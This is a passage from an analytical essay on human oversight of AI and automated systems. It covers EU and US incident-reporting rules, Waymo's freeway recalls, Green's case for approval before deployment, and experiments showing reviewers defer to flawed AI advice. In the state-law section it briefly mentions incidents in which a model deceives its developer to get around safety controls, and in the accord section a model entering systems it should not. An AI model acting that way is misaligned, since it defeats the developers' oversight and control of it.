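The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which companies adapt for many different uses. Those rules include reporting duties for the largest models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

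American states have also concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if death or serious injury is an imminent risk. The narrow definition of an incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can also report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting and takes effect in January 2027.

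California's ordinary limit is longer than the EU's limit for a death, but its emergency limit is much shorter. The larger difference is that the state laws are about catastrophes, so a benefits office could refuse thousands of part-time workers without triggering either of them.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has responded to the same kind of failure more than once. Its filing with the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) describes six incidents in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.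 The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.

The engineers found that the software had sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which for these cars meant a software update. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and made them slow down there. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Named committees at Waymo had the power to restrict the service, and the company diagnosed and repaired the fault. This met most of the requirements of the response view.

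The repair did not stop the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and video of it spread widely, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo made a change that day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones.

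On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV announced the bar six days later. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will lift it once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

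Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall for closed freeway lanes has no final repair, and for now the cars stay off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer and then briefly lost sight of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update for this second problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

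Containment went well once it was broad enough. Waymo owns every car and can restrict the whole fleet at once. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so it was also acting on near misses. But the narrower restriction of 6 November failed within three days, and a regulator imposed a complete bar in California before the company paused freeway rides everywhere.

Waymo's repairs were less successful, and not only on freeways. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars for an update because some had passed stopped school buses. NHTSA is now investigating whether that update failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Flooding is a less clear example. On 20 April 2026 a Waymo drove into floodwater, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the company restricted driving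 near likely floods the same day. But in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

These cases weaken the claim that people repair well once a failure is visible. Waymo's engineers knew what had gone wrong and had full control of the machines, but they still needed more than one attempt. Failed repairs are easier to find, though, because successful ones don't make the news.

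A supporter of the response view could also point to Waymo's overall record. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. If these figures are right, keeping the cars off the road until they could handle every closed lane would have led to more injuries than it prevented. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and the cars change too often to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. The totals are also weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones.

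California also has a form of containment that doesn't depend on the company's judgement. Under rules described by Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars during an incident. Cars already inside must leave, and if they don't, the state can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

### Errors that nobody notices

Waymo's cars failed in front of road crews, police officers and passengers with phones, and journalists also looked for failures. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* describes a CNN analysis from June that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, which Waymo called largely isolated incidents. Even on public streets, many failures go unreported. A California State Assembly paper quotes an assessment that the reported cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly in San Francisco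 were "likely a fraction" of the total, because few people are about late at night and many would not think to call the emergency services.

No bystander sees a benefit being wrongly refused. Each part-time worker receives one letter and cannot see that hundreds of others have received the same one. If none of them complains and no adviser spots the pattern, nobody opens an incident and the later steps do not happen. The law does not solve this problem, because the time limits in Article 73 start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

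Palmer's live monitoring would help with some of these errors. It should detect a sudden rise in refusals after an update, but it would probably miss a mistake the tool had made since its first day, because the normal refusal rate would already reflect it.

Monitoring also brings back the problem Brandwine describes. The nurses in his emergency room respond to alarms, as the response view asks people to do, but they stop doing it well because most of the alarms are false. Staff who sort complaints or watch a dashboard may tire in the same way. An organisation can check a random sample of ordinary decisions for silent errors, but then somebody has to review outputs that are nearly always right.

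## The view that the main check belongs before deployment

Supporters of the institutional view think the most important check on an AI tool should come before an organisation buys it. A benefits office might have clerks approve every decision its tool proposes, or let the tool decide and sample the results for silent errors, but both checks happen after the purchase. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments promise a human check when they should be asking whether an algorithm is fit to use at all. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. His criticism therefore doesn't extend to audits or public control of the technology.

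### What 41 policies rely on

Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world. They are 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. He sorted them by the kind of human involvement they rely on.

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Green objects that a person usually makes the final decision in courts and child welfare, so these rules don't cover many of the most controversial tools. Organisations can also easily avoid the rules by having a person rubber-stamp the automated decision. Twelve of the laws let people ask for human intervention afterwards, but many people don't know they have this right or lack the means to use it. Any intervention also comes after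 the decision has already harmed them.

Another 14 documents stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The company behind COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, encourages staff to override a score when their professional judgement differs. Green replies that people tend to use this discretion badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were.

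The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful". None defines the word, but Green finds three requirements in them. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information. He points out that judges can already disagree with risk scores, which has led to the results just described. He shares the EDPS's doubts about explanations, and adds that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

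Green says that the "vast majority" of research supports him, but he does not count the studies for and against. He also cites an exception, an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence from courts is also open to interpretation, because a judge who detains someone with a low score may be considering something the score leaves out. A higher detention rate therefore does not prove that the overrides were mistakes, though the racial difference is harder to defend.

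### How a reviewer can make a bad tool acceptable

Green argues that if reviewers cannot do what these policies expect, the policies do harm as well as failing to help, because they reassure people about algorithms they would otherwise reject. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether judges could use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing. The court worried that the scores contained errors and biases and might violate the defendant's right to due process, but it allowed them as long as judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

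Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating. If a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it does change sentences, its errors matter, and a judge's discretion does little to protect against them. He thinks the court should have decided whether COMPAS was good enough to show to judges at all. If officials distrust a tool so much that they expect staff to override it often, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

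Green also makes an objection that would stand even if reviewers caught every error. Some people oppose police facial recognition because they object to the surveillance itself, however accurate it is. He fears that effective review would make such systems harder to oppose. Experiments on reviewers cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the police should be allowed to do.

### Justification first, then approval

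Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for a high-stakes decision would have to produce evidence that its particular arrangement for human oversight works, and then get public approval. He rejects a general ban on algorithms in government, but he also says that leaving algorithms to run by themselves would be the wrong response to the flaws in human oversight.

The agency would begin with a written report. If the proposed use crosses a "red line", as Green believes police facial recognition does, the agency should drop it. Otherwise it should consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion, and how far it can trust the algorithm given the stakes. Trust requires rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and openness about the code, the training data and how developers built the system. Green combines the two considerations as follows.

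| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision | People make all or most of the decision; the algorithm contributes only where rigorous research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People make all or most of the decision; the algorithm contributes only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People make the whole decision |

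For example, a benefits office might let well-tested software calculate a payment from a confirmed wage. Deciding whether a bereaved claimant had a good excuse for a late form requires discretion, so the office would leave that to a person unless it had evidence that software improved such decisions.

Green argues that testing an algorithm alone is not enough if people will work with it. He wants experiments on people using the algorithm, first with members of the public, who are quick to recruit, and then with the kind of staff who will do the job. The agency should adopt the algorithm only if these experiments suggest that decisions will improve and that staff can do the checking expected of them. Until then, in his view, everyone should assume that the checking will not work. The agency's report must also include a plan for monitoring after adoption, such as recording overrides and looking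 for racial disparities in them.

The agency would then publish the report, and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at a public meeting and get the City Council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

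Under such a system, HMRC would have needed evidence for the process it rolled out, not only for its pilot. But this protection works only if the law explicitly requires a new review when the workflow changes.

### The moral crumple zone

Green also objects to how responsibility is assigned when a system fails. Detroit police once arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies that produced the system all blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet by the chief's account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

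*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much water in the system. This was a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the auxiliary tank they relied on instead gave a false reading. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Newspapers still reported the accident mainly as human error.

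The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is relevant to how regulators approve AI. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they put the plane into a stall from which they never recovered. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The standard does not cover how well people manage the handover. When a handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still officially worked, so the failure is attributed to the pilot alone.

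Elish does not claim that operators are blameless or that every accident fits the pattern. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the software and the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and the press did not report the accidents until after months of inquiry. Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her evidence is about public perceptions, especially in America, and she leaves legal liability to others.

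### When failing to check is negligent

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have braked in time, were switched off. The safety driver was apparently watching a television show. Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the driver was charged with negligent homicide.

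A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care. To decide what is reasonable, American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that a second look at a scan costs $20, and that without it there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $100, so skipping the second look seems negligent. But if a radiologist who looked again would catch only one error in ten, the second look would prevent just $10 of expected loss, and would not be worth its cost. The formula can require a check only if the check is reasonably likely to work.

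Htin considers an extreme case of this problem, in which a hospital buys a tool because it finds patterns that no clinician can see. The burden of verifying its output is then practically infinite. A court might find that nobody was negligent, or it might reason backwards from the injury and blame the clinician. Htin argues that a law requiring people to do a task they cannot do reliably is in effect "mandating a breach of duty".

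He proposes to put more of the duty on organisations. A deployer would have to design a checking job that people can do, and train them on the system's failures. If a system caused unexplained harm, a court would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system after release and report failures. This is mostly a proposal to change the law, and the duty to monitor and report supports the response view as much as the institutional one.

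English law already puts some responsibility on both the professional and the organisation. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on liability for AI harms. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, notes that the statement is not binding and that negligence remains the main basis for claims against professionals who use AI. According to another firm, CMS, professionals could be liable under the draft for failing to oversee AI output. Frank and Costa (2026) explain in *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* that professionals can also fall below the standard of care by failing to use AI. A doctor could therefore face a claim for relying too much on an AI tool or for failing to use it.

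In medicine, however, an injured patient may be able to sue the hospital as well as the doctor. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that clinicians must still exercise professional judgement, but that National Health Service trusts, which run the hospitals, owe patients a "non-delegable" duty of care when they use AI. A trust cannot escape such a duty by giving the work to somebody else. This should help the patient to get compensation from the trust, although newspapers may still blame the radiologist.

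Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* also focuses on the organisation. On its account of American negligence law, the main question is how people used the tool and whether the division of authority made the harm foreseeable. A court applying this account would examine the conduct of the manager who gave a clerk 200 cases a day, as well as the clerk's.

### A reviewer makes machine judging seem fair

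Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested something close to Green's claim that a human reviewer reassures people. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The researchers also varied how thoroughly the human reviewed the case.

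People generally see a machine's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. In these experiments, adding a human reviewer eliminated the difference, even when the reviewer did very little. The difference disappeared among White and conservative participants but only shrank among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal reviewer makes a seriously flawed algorithm look legitimate.

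The result supports Green's worry because the experiments measured opinions of the process, and a reviewer who barely looks at a case will hardly make the decision more accurate. Suppose two courts use the same faulty tool, and the judge spends an hour on each case in one court and two minutes in the other. If the public finds both courts equally fair, the second has little reason to pay for longer reviews. People who would have opposed the tool if it had decided cases alone may also stop objecting once a judge signs the result.

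A supporter of human review could answer that fairness involves more than accuracy. A defendant may reasonably want to be judged by a person who can be persuaded and who has to answer for the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the machine. The supporter could add that if a review takes only two minutes, it should be made longer. I think both points are right in principle, but they depend on the judge being open to persuasion. The experiments suggest that public opinion is a poor way of finding out whether the judge is, so somebody would have to measure the review itself.

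### What nobody can approve in advance

The most obvious objection to the institutional view is that no approval process can foresee everything. Elish observes that nobody can program an automated system for every possible event, and that most accidents involve unanticipated combinations of circumstances. A council could approve a hospital's scan-reading tool after excellent tests, and a year later a new scanning protocol could make the tool miss bleeds. Someone would then have to notice the problem and have the power to act on it.

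Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, thinks that designers can foresee more than people assume. His example is a counter-terrorism system that looks for suspicious vehicles. A white van means little by itself, so officers rely on its location, the time of day and how the driver behaves. He argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide officers, designers can build them into the model, which will apply them more consistently than people under pressure. But designers cannot build in a cue nobody has thought of, and Santoro accepts that managers must keep monitoring the results, as Green does in proposing a monitoring plan.

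The disagreement is mainly about what an agency should do while it has no evidence that human review works. Most of the policies in Green's survey let the agency use the algorithm as long as a person is involved. Green would have it wait. But he cites research in which algorithms made more accurate and fairer predictions than public servants, and where that is true, waiting leaves people subject to worse decisions. He replies that agencies can improve their decisions in other ways in the meantime.

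Public approval doesn't rule out harmful tools either. A city council might approve one that most residents like but that mainly harms a minority. Green's red lines are meant to prevent this, but the same majority may elect the people who draw them.

### Testing the reviewer as well as the machine

One way to combine prior approval with human review is to make regulators test whether the review works. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine recommended that the Act require randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The article argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if its overseers could not prevent its biases. It also described an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations,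 even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

The Act as adopted requires a design that people can oversee, but it does not require a trial that tests the person and the machine together. Such a trial would close the gap that Elish found in autopilot certification.

A benefits office could test a tool before deployment on 1,000 old claims whose right answers it has established. It would randomly assign clerks to decide the claims with or without the tool's proposals, then compare the accuracy of the two groups and of the tool alone. In the group with the tool, it would also measure how often clerks catch the tool's errors and how often they override its correct proposals.

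An accurate tool makes few errors, so it is hard to measure how well people catch them. If the tool is right 95% of the time, only 50 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. If the clerks correct 25 of those, their measured catch rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 64%. Halving that uncertainty would take about 4,000 claims. The office could test fewer claims by including more errors, but clerks will probably be more alert when every second claim contains a mistake than when one in 20 does.

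A trial before sale may also be a poor predictor of how people will use a tool in a particular workplace. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms changes over time and that staff respond differently depending on local arrangements. A provider might test its tool on rested volunteers and then sell it to an office with a backlog. Regulators would need to repeat the test in that office, and again after major changes.

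### The auditors due by 31 December

In September 2026, six of the largest AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes as four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

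Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines announced in December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committee meet by then.

Green would probably welcome the board's role, because it makes senior people answerable for the controls. Little else in the accord resembles his proposal. The accord has no legal force, Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, although the text suggests that lawmakers might later turn it into law. It doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, and it doesn't give the public a vote on whether a company may release a model.

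The auditors are supposed to check whether a company's safeguards work, for example whether it would notice a model getting into computer systems it should not enter. They won't check whether a benefits office should use that model to assess claims, or whether the clerks there would catch its mistakes. Since the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, the first auditors may have to start work without an agreed standard.

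## Whether reviewers notice the machine's errors in controlled tests

Because an organisation seldom knows which of its tool's outputs are wrong, researchers plant the errors themselves and count how many people catch.

### A heart-sound classifier that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but they had edited its answers so that its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that, and zero on the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly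 wrong.

With the AI's advice, participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every answer the AI gave in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. With only two possible answers, someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have caught about half of them.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The others had to give their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. The researchers expected this second arrangement, a form of *cognitive forcing*, to help people detect and override the AI's errors, but it didn't. In the last block, the final answers of people who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the difference is too uncertain to show that judging first does harm.

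In the group that judged first, the accuracy of first answers stayed about the same throughout the experiment, so these participants had not become worse at hearing murmurs. But they sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the machine's.

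Few participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Other tasks give much higher figures, but spotting some errors is easier than noticing that errors are becoming more frequent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with a biased AI, 82% of participants said when asked that they had detected errors, and 93% did if the researchers had warned them beforehand.

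The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, who still practise under supervision. Only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no difference to the results, though 11 people are too few to be sure of that. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results, although the steady first answers make this less likely. Few real systems will go from 90% to zero within 40 cases.

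### Better than the machine but worse than alone

From the second block on, participants did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. They corrected many of its errors, but its wrong advice also led them to make errors they would not have made on their own.

If *p* is again the share of AI outputs that are correct, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, a reviewer's final accuracy is

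$$p(1-f) + (1-p)c.$$

A hypothetical doctor classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly without help. Correct advice from an AI raises her accuracy to 90%, and wrong advice lowers it to 55%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she scores 86.5%. With one that is right half the time, she scores 72.5%. She still catches more than half of that AI's errors and is far more accurate than it is, but she would do better without it. The AI must be right about 57% of the time for her to do as well with it as she does alone. An audit that compared her accuracy only with the AI's would record a success even if the AI were well below that level.

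In the first block of the experiment, by contrast, the AI was right about nine sounds in ten but participants were right about only 81%, so they must have rejected many correct answers. If they caught none of the AI's errors, their false override rate was about 10%. If they caught all of them, it was about 21%. Either way, it was more than a ninth of the catch rate, which is high enough for overrides to lower accuracy when the AI is right nine times in ten.

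### Marks that teachers could check by counting

Heart sounds are difficult to interpret, so someone who disagrees with the AI about one has some reason for self-doubt. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a much easier task. They showed them a piece of student work with a checklist that labelled each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers.

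The work came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the suggestion to either a colleague or an AI grader. They measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who accepted the suggestion would be three points off.

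When given the harsh suggestion, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, subjects and counties, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error under the colleague label. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

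With the lenient suggestion, the gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. This estimate is much less precise, with plausible effects ranging from 0.63 points in the AI's favour to 0.41 against it, so the experiment does not rule out some extra deference to lenient AI marks. The headline of Monash University's press release about the research, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, fits only the harsh marks.

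Teachers made large marking errors regardless of who they thought had suggested the mark, even with the answer on the screen. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much of the error the suggestion caused. Some teachers may, for example, give a weak student credit for effort even without one.

The researchers suggest that teachers deferred to a harsh AI because they saw it as competent and responsible. They asked teachers about this only after the marking, and they call the evidence suggestive. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient case.

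These teachers were, on average, slightly reluctant to let AI grade, rating their willingness at −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. The extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their counterparts, so the finding that confident users are worse overseers needs to be tested in another experiment.

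### Recruiters who knew that the AI could discriminate

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Monash University that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." The European Commission's Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, which the EDPS cites, supports her view. In that experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues told participants exactly what was wrong with the AI.

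The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers under a time limit and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained AI models to predict how well each person did. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other details, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

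Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers gave 477 of them the generic AI, 474 the fair AI and 460 no AI. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the plus or minus the AI gave each applicant for gender and nationality.

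The professionals' oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the professionals' choices but not nationality bias. Many had their own preferences, and Italians tended to favour Italians and Germans to favour Germans.

It is less clear that the professionals deferred to the machine. In an early account, the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's in-house policy design team, wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". Its later paper, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasised that they were equally likely to follow the fair AI or the discriminatory one. Both descriptions can be true if people gave little weight to either system. The paper also describes two failures. The discriminatory AI shifted people's choices towards its own recommendations, and people overrode the fair AI to suit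 their own preferences.

Following the generic AI was also not a mistake in the same sense as accepting a mark of 5 for work that deserved 8. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair AI (about 92% against 85%), and the professionals earned more if they chose high performers. So the experiment mainly tests whether people act on a flaw they know about when acting may cost them money. The finding that professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness has weaker support than the main experiment's results, because it comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers.

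### Training and experience

Article 26 of the AI Act relies on trained overseers, so it matters whether training protects people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

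Assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. Doctors given sound recommendations averaged 85% and those given flawed ones averaged 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if performance on the others was unaffected, doctors lost about 28 points on each flawed case. Doctors did not have to use the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician, a New England Journal of Medicine site, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

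Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so, as Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the trial shows that training did not prevent the effect but not whether training reduced it. Every doctor could also consult ChatGPT, so nobody knows what they would have scored without it. If they would have scored 75%, sound advice raised scores by ten points and flawed advice lowered them by only two. If they would have scored 85%, sound advice added nothing and the whole difference is harm from flawed advice.

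An older and better-known experiment has the same gap. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

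| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The fall in accuracy is partly due to losing helpful advice and partly due to receiving misleading advice, and the study's design cannot separate the two effects.

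*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how the same readers assessed brain scans with and without AI. When the software wrongly marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This is encouraging for hospitals that can afford experts, but the study had only nine readers in all.

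Errors of omission may be harder to notice than these errors of commission, even for professionals. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The test set was small and contained far more AI errors than normal work would, but these readers had found many of the same cancers unaided.

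### Doctors who saw how their patients did

In practice, doctors sometimes learn whether a treatment worked, which could teach them that an AI's advice is poor. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments. In the first, 105 doctors each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

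The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its effectiveness was 50 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100. Yet the doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

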